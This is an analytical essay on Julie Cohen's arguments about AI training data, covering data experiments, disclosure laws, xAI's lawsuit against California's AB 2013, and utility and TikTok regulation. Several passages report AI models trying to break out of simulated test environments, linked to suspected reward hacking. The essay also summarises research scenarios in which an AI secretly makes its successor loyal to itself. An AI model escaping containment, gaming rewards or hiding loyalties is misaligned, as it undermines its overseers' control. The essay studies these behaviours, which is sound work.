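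Anthropic did not find a definite cause of the biased reasoning. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to break out of their test environments more often than others, but it has not confirmed this. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate how training and deployment produce the motives behind such incidents.

### Changing what a model reads first

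Cohen's emphasis on data also has experimental support. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, changing only the material about AI in their initial training data. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model received ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. Two more received the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

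The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current system's goals. The artificial documents were based on some of these scenarios, so the researchers kept others back to test whether the effects would carry over to them.

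| Initial training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios used for the documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on good examples kept its advantage after later training. When all the models had gone through the same further stages and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the later training dealt mostly with misuse by users, so these figures do not show how well later training aimed at the same faults would have worked.

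This is good evidence that the text a model is first trained on can affect how it behaves, and that later training does not always remove the effect. It is much weaker evidence for Cohen's more specific theory, because Tice and colleagues varied text about AI, which has little to do with whether a platform built its systems to hold attention. Some of the natural text they removed may have come from safety researchers describing how AI could go wrong. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad material, and the model given extra bad examples behaved better after later training than the one given ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct, in which case cleaner data will not always produce a better model.

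*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of Cohen's claim about attention. The researchers further trained four existing models on posts from X. The "junk" set contained short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and the control set contained long posts with none. As the share of junk rose from 0 to 100%, one model, Llama 3 8B, fell from 72.1 to 57.2 on a set of school science questions. Its psychopathy score on a personality questionnaire rose from 39.7 to 75.7.

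The questionnaire seems too unstable for the second result to be strong evidence of "sociopathy". The model scored only 2.2 before any of this training, so even the control posts, which were long and unpopular, raised its score a great deal. An equal mixture of junk and control posts also produced a lower score than the control posts alone. The decline in reasoning was more consistent. Xing and colleagues also found that a post's popularity predicted the harm better than its length did, which fits Cohen's view that engagement leaves a pattern in the data beyond the obvious features of the content.

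The two experiments used small models, while developers of large ones mix social media with other sources and filter what they collect. The results make it reasonable to treat training data as one cause of bad behaviour, but they don't show that platforms' pursuit of attention is the main cause. The evidence that later training contributed to the break-ins is more direct.

### Has more power made the faults worse?

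Open-source advocates can point out that Xing and colleagues could retrain Llama only because Meta had published its weights. But the experiment with models built from scratch also required open data, so Cohen's complaint about secret datasets still applies. Outsiders can train Llama on additional material and observe the effect, but they cannot remove anything from Meta's original data and train the model again.

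Accelerationists can answer Cohen by pointing to AI's progress. By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which does not look like the "looming failure" she saw in the attempt to reach AGI by brute force. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a formal proof and developers can therefore reward a model for correct proofs rather than plausible ones. Few claims about history or current events can be checked this way, and a model that proves theorems may still invent a newspaper article. Cohen can also reply that training on checked answers uses data better instead of just using more of it, which is close to what she recommends.

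Her sources on invented citations date from early 2025 and concern much older models, so they cannot show whether factual errors have become more or less common since. To test her prediction properly, researchers would need to compare the error rates of larger and smaller models trained on the same kind of web data.

Tests of models' behaviour provide better evidence. When Anthropic gave its models tasks they could not complete without breaking out of a simulated enclosure, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to break out in 56% of runs and the later Mythos 5 in 59%. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, never tried. This counts against Cohen's near certainty that more powerful models will behave worse. It does not vindicate the accelerationists' view that greater capability will correct such faults, because Anthropic credits the improvement mainly to changes in training. The company had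 left some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

### A suspicion about motives

Cohen has a "very strong suspicion" that at least some leading developers and their investors know about the problems with their data and find talk of models and risks a useful distraction. She mostly leaves discussion of their motives to her work on oligarchy.

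Some facts are consistent with this claim. Meta, for example, has campaigned for open models while defending the secrecy of its datasets to the American government. But competition and copyright lawsuits also give companies reasons to hide their data, even if they don't care whether the public is worried about something else.

Anthropic's disclosures are also hard to explain as mere distraction, since they include embarrassing mistakes in how it trained its own models. Its published search for causes did focus on reinforcement learning and gave little attention to web data, perhaps because the company thought the cause lay in reinforcement learning. Safety researchers elsewhere have studied the data directly. The team that trained models with and without text about AI has published its models and data, and one of its members works at the British government's AI Security Institute.

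## What does Cohen propose for AI, and where does she disagree with other LPE scholars?

Cohen's emphasis on training data also sets her apart from scholars who share most of her aims. Several people in or near the LPE movement want to govern AI companies and platforms through public utility regulation, the rules for essential services such as electricity. These rules traditionally cover prices, fair access and duties to serve. In Part III of *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen accepts much of this approach but argues that it neglects where AI's data comes from.

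### The case for utility rules

K. Sabeel Rahman, a cofounder of the LPE Project, argued in *The New Utilities* (2018) that when a company controls something everyone else needs, the government can keep it out of neighbouring businesses, require it to serve everyone fairly, or set up a public alternative. *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2023), a textbook by Morgan Ricks, Ganesh Sitaraman, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand, treats transport, energy, banking and digital platforms as a single field of law.

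Tejas Narechania and Sitaraman applied these ideas to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI applications run on models, which need cloud computing, which in turn needs advanced chips. A few companies dominate the chips and the cloud. A company that rents computing power to AI startups and also builds its own models could overcharge the startups or make them wait. Structural separation would forbid the company from owning both businesses, while a non-discrimination rule would let it keep both but require it to offer everyone the same terms.

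Regulators have long used such rules in other industries. They can impose them in advance, without taking years to prove that a company broke antitrust law, and without a theory of what makes a good model or dataset. The rules also address everyone's dependence on the same few suppliers, which cleaner data would not change. Cohen calls proposals to widen access to data centres and computing power "surely good ideas".

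### Electricity and water

Cohen objects that utility law secures access to a service but does little to govern how the system is designed or what goes into it. A regulator can guarantee every household a fairly priced connection to the grid without deciding whether the power comes from coal, nuclear plants, dams, wind or sunlight. A city's water may likewise come from a river, an aquifer, a desalination plant or a watershed hundreds of miles away. These choices greatly affect the climate and future supply, but the traditional model left them mostly to the companies.

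Some companies that benefited from rules meant to secure cheap inputs now resist changes to those rules. American law limits pollution from power plants mainly through separate statutes, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Cohen thinks AI needs an equivalent, because people can also produce data in ways that degrade the whole system. On her account, a rule that gave every startup equal access to a platform's data would spread the same faults to more models. Cheaper access to computing power could also deepen the industry's dependence on huge data centres that use a lot of energy.

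This criticism is a little unfair to utility law. Many state commissions review plans for power plants before companies build them, and many states require utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources. Cohen could reply that lawmakers added some of these requirements to a model built around prices and access, but lawmakers could make similar additions for AI. Her disagreement with Narechania and Sitaraman therefore seems to be mostly about priorities.

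Elettra Bietti, another legal scholar of technology, is closer to Cohen. Her *Data is Infrastructure* (2024) argues that antitrust experts still see data too narrowly, even when they recognise it as an input that gives some companies an advantage. She wants regulation in the public interest that goes beyond forced sharing and separation of data. But she considers data inseparable from algorithms, chips and platform interfaces, whereas Cohen wants to examine datasets apart from models. Cohen's approach makes it easier to write rules for datasets, but Bietti's may fit the evidence better, since both the initial data and the later training affect what a model does.

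### Disclosing how developers build datasets

Cohen offers her proposals as a "Pandora's Box" of options rather than as draft legislation. She would start by requiring developers to disclose where their data comes from and how they organise it. Timnit Gebru and other researchers have already designed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components, and some companies use parts of the design. Cohen wants a regulator to make disclosure compulsory and check it, because private auditors did a poor job of checking disclosures in financial markets. Developers sometimes object that disclosure would violate privacy. She replies that they can describe a dataset's origins and structure without publishing its contents.

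California has partly done this with AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must post a summary covering 12 topics, including the sources and size of their datasets, when the developer collected the data, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. The law has no exemption for small companies. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

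The results so far are vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and xAI's is similar. An illustrator could not tell from either disclosure whether a model had been trained on a particular drawing. The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, and the official template is more specific. It includes a list, by domain name, of the largest sources of data the developer scraped from the web, so readers could at least see whether a model was trained heavily on Reddit.

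Neither law requires developers to disclose the information Cohen most wants. A developer could truthfully report that it used public social media posts without revealing whether it had favoured the most widely shared ones.

Frontier safety laws, which apply to developers of the most powerful models, require a different kind of information. The dates below for SB 53 and the RAISE Act come from a November 2026 report by The Paypers, a financial news site.

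| Law | What developers must publish | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | A summary of training data | In force, with an appeal pending |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | A summary of training content | The duty began in August 2025, but models already on sale then have until August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework and information about risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
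| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework, under rules similar to SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A company could comply with SB 53 without saying anything about social media in its training data, and with AB 2013 without having a plan for an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. Someone who accepts Cohen's account of AI's faults therefore has no reason to oppose the safety laws, but would want the data laws to require much more.

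### The case against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block AB 2013. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The company says that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. The attack is striking because the law demands so little. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes it as "modest on its face".

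American courts treat a duty to publish information as a regulation of speech, and much depends on which test they apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three possibilities:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
- Under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
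- Under the *Zauderer* test, the state may require factual and uncontroversial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest, if they do not impose an undue burden. Most disclosure laws survive.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He thought it probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries help people compare products, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end.

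Some free-speech advocates support the state. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues for a relaxed test because accurate information about AI systems helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. Cohen's proposal could be consistent with this advice if a regulator asked what share of a dataset came from posts that a platform had promoted. It would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge if companies had to assess how badly their data distorted public debate. Parts of the frontier safety laws may also be more vulnerable than AB 2013, because assessing risk requires judgment. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks they posed to children.

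### Treating bad data like a hazardous chemical

Rahman and Zephyr Teachout have proposed banning behavioural advertising, which uses records of people's activity to choose the adverts they see. Cohen likes the idea but thinks it would affect AI only indirectly, since platforms could still collect the records and developers could train AI on them.

For AI, Cohen would borrow from the regulation of chemicals that are dangerous in any amount. Regulators remove such chemicals from the supply chain, starting with the manufacturer. She would restrict three kinds of data: behavioural data about engagement, data from paid promotion, and data from "coordinated inauthentic activity", such as networks of fake accounts. She would also have regulators supervise the use of synthetic data.

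The scope of the restriction on engagement data is unclear. If it covered only records of clicks and likes, a language model trained on the posts might change very little. If it covered everything people wrote in response to a platform's incentives, developers would lose most social media posts as training data. The other categories are clearer in principle but hard to detect, because some influencers hide their payments and well-made bots resemble people.

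The comparison with chemicals also requires evidence that even small amounts do harm. The experiment with popular posts from X suggests only that a model's reasoning gets worse as the share of those posts in the data grows, so a cap on that share would fit the evidence better than a ban.

Cohen sets the First Amendment aside in a footnote. She says that, properly understood, it "should not be a serious objection" to economic regulation of datasets, and that discussing it fully would take up too much of the article. This is a reasonable way to explore ideas, but it leaves out what may be the biggest legal obstacle. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing. AI developers could cite that decision against limits on the data they use.

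In the AB 2013 case, xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias, citing a legislative analysis. Judge Bernal rejected the argument because the cited passage reported a supporter's testimony and nothing in the statute was meant to steer what models produce. The case suggests that a law based on Cohen's article would be easier to attack than AB 2013, because its declared purpose would be to make models produce less antisocial material.

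### Using less data and energy

Cohen also wants to reduce the scale of AI. She proposes that the federal government fund research into models that learn from small, carefully chosen datasets and need less computing power. She cites the Chinese system DeepSeek as an example that appears to save computing power, though perhaps not data. Federal agencies would refuse to buy AI systems that would make them dependent on distorted or wasteful data practices. She also wants direct limits on the scale of data collection and energy use, but she does not say where to set them.

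Higher energy prices probably would not be enough, because the leading developers "can well afford their outrageous power bills". Electricity and water regulators have had the same trouble with rich customers, who pay the surcharge and keep consuming. A national limit might shift energy use without reducing it, because AI developers could move some of their training to another country. Bitcoin miners have avoided restrictions by moving abroad or by hijacking other people's computers.

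This partly conflicts with the antimonopoly programme, because total energy use could rise if regulators made computing power cheaper and easier for startups to obtain. Cohen recognises that policies for different parts of the industry affect one another, but she does not explain how a regulator should choose between more competition and less consumption.

### Data under public control

Cohen's most constructive proposal draws on the work of Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar who uses Cohen's *Between Truth and Power* to explain how companies came to treat data almost as capital. In *Democratic Data*, Viljoen argues that companies collect data mainly to learn about populations. Data from one person helps them make predictions about others who share some of that person's characteristics. For example, police might train software on photographs of tattoos that people had posted online, then use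 it to identify suspected gang members. A man who had never posted anything could come under suspicion because his tattoo looked like someone else's.

Neither a right to control his own data nor a right to be paid for it would help him. Viljoen therefore wants public institutions in which the people affected have a say in why and how data is collected. She also thinks such institutions could support socially useful data collection that individual rights might prevent.

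Cohen suggests building on Viljoen's idea of public data trusts, which would manage data on the public's behalf. Researchers would develop viewpoint-neutral standards for a publicly maintained dataset. She points to libraries as a model because they have long organised knowledge for public use. She doubts that copyright would achieve the same thing, because much of the worst material is also copyrighted and licensing it would not improve its quality.

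Public control could let the government misuse the data. Cohen herself has warned about the Trump administration's access to federal databases and Palantir's work to combine them. A trust would need protection from the government that created it. Cohen recognises this problem but has not solved it, and she lists defence against authoritarian attacks, including domestic ones, as a subject for research. A trust would also have to decide who speaks for the people in the data when their interests conflict.

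### The disagreement over TikTok

Other scholars worry more than Cohen does about what governments might do with power over platforms. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen cites several of them for the view that overly intrusive regulation would undermine users' rights. One is Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar who wrote about the TikTok ban on the LPE Blog in January 2025, so the concern exists within the movement's own forum as well as among its opponents. Lakier also shares some of Cohen's doubts about utility law. Cohen cites a review by Lakier and Josh Macey as a criticism of how Ricks and his co-authors define a utility.

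A 2024 federal law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, finding that the threat of Chinese access to users' data was a sufficient reason. Law360's *Justices' TikTok Ruling Sets Stage for 1st Amendment Battle* predicted a wider fight over regulating "nonexpressive activity" on social media. The ruling helps Cohen's argument because the Court accepted concern about data as a justification for a law that could have closed a forum with about 170 million American users.

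Cohen nevertheless thinks people on both sides of the case misunderstood the problem. In her view, law professors who supported TikTok in court confused control of data with control of content. She also criticises Sitaraman and a group of former national security officials for treating manipulation through data as a problem of foreign ownership. An American owner could use the same data in the same way. An early 2026 deal supports her on this point. It kept TikTok running by giving most of its American business to new investors, including Oracle, one of the companies in her survey of founders' power.

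The civil libertarians' concern is still serious. *TikTok on the Clock*, a University of Miami Law Review article, points out that the evidence of actual harm was largely classified or speculative, and that courts often defer to the government when it invokes foreign threats. A government that disliked what people were saying on a platform could cite its data practices and achieve the same result. A well-meaning regulator could follow Cohen's distinction between data and content, but judges would still struggle to recognise a dishonest regulator.

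### Who would enforce the new rules?

Cohen's proposals need a government that can make technology companies obey it. Yet in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, she calls the power of tech oligarchs "largely impervious" to traditional economic regulation and says their companies practise "routine and flamboyant defiance".

Cohen can answer that she is proposing new tools, including "oligarch-sized sticks" against excessive consumption by the very rich. But she does not say what these would be, and most of her more detailed proposals are familiar duties for companies, such as documenting their data, keeping some of it out of their models and using less energy. A founder who can ignore other shareholders could resist these duties as freely as any others.

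Cohen also argues that the largest platforms are unusually able to comply with burdensome laws, since they already run costly operations to handle copyright complaints, data protection and police requests. On this view they lack the will to comply, which a determined regulator might change. xAI provides a small test. The company, which Musk controls, went to court over AB 2013 but also published a disclosure. This is some evidence against defiance, although such a general summary probably burdened xAI very little.

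The greater difficulty is that Cohen relies heavily on federal grants and purchasing, yet believes that oligarchs are reshaping the federal government to suit themselves. State governments can solve only part of this problem. California can require xAI to describe its data without federal help, but it cannot decide what federal agencies buy, and Congress could override the state's law.
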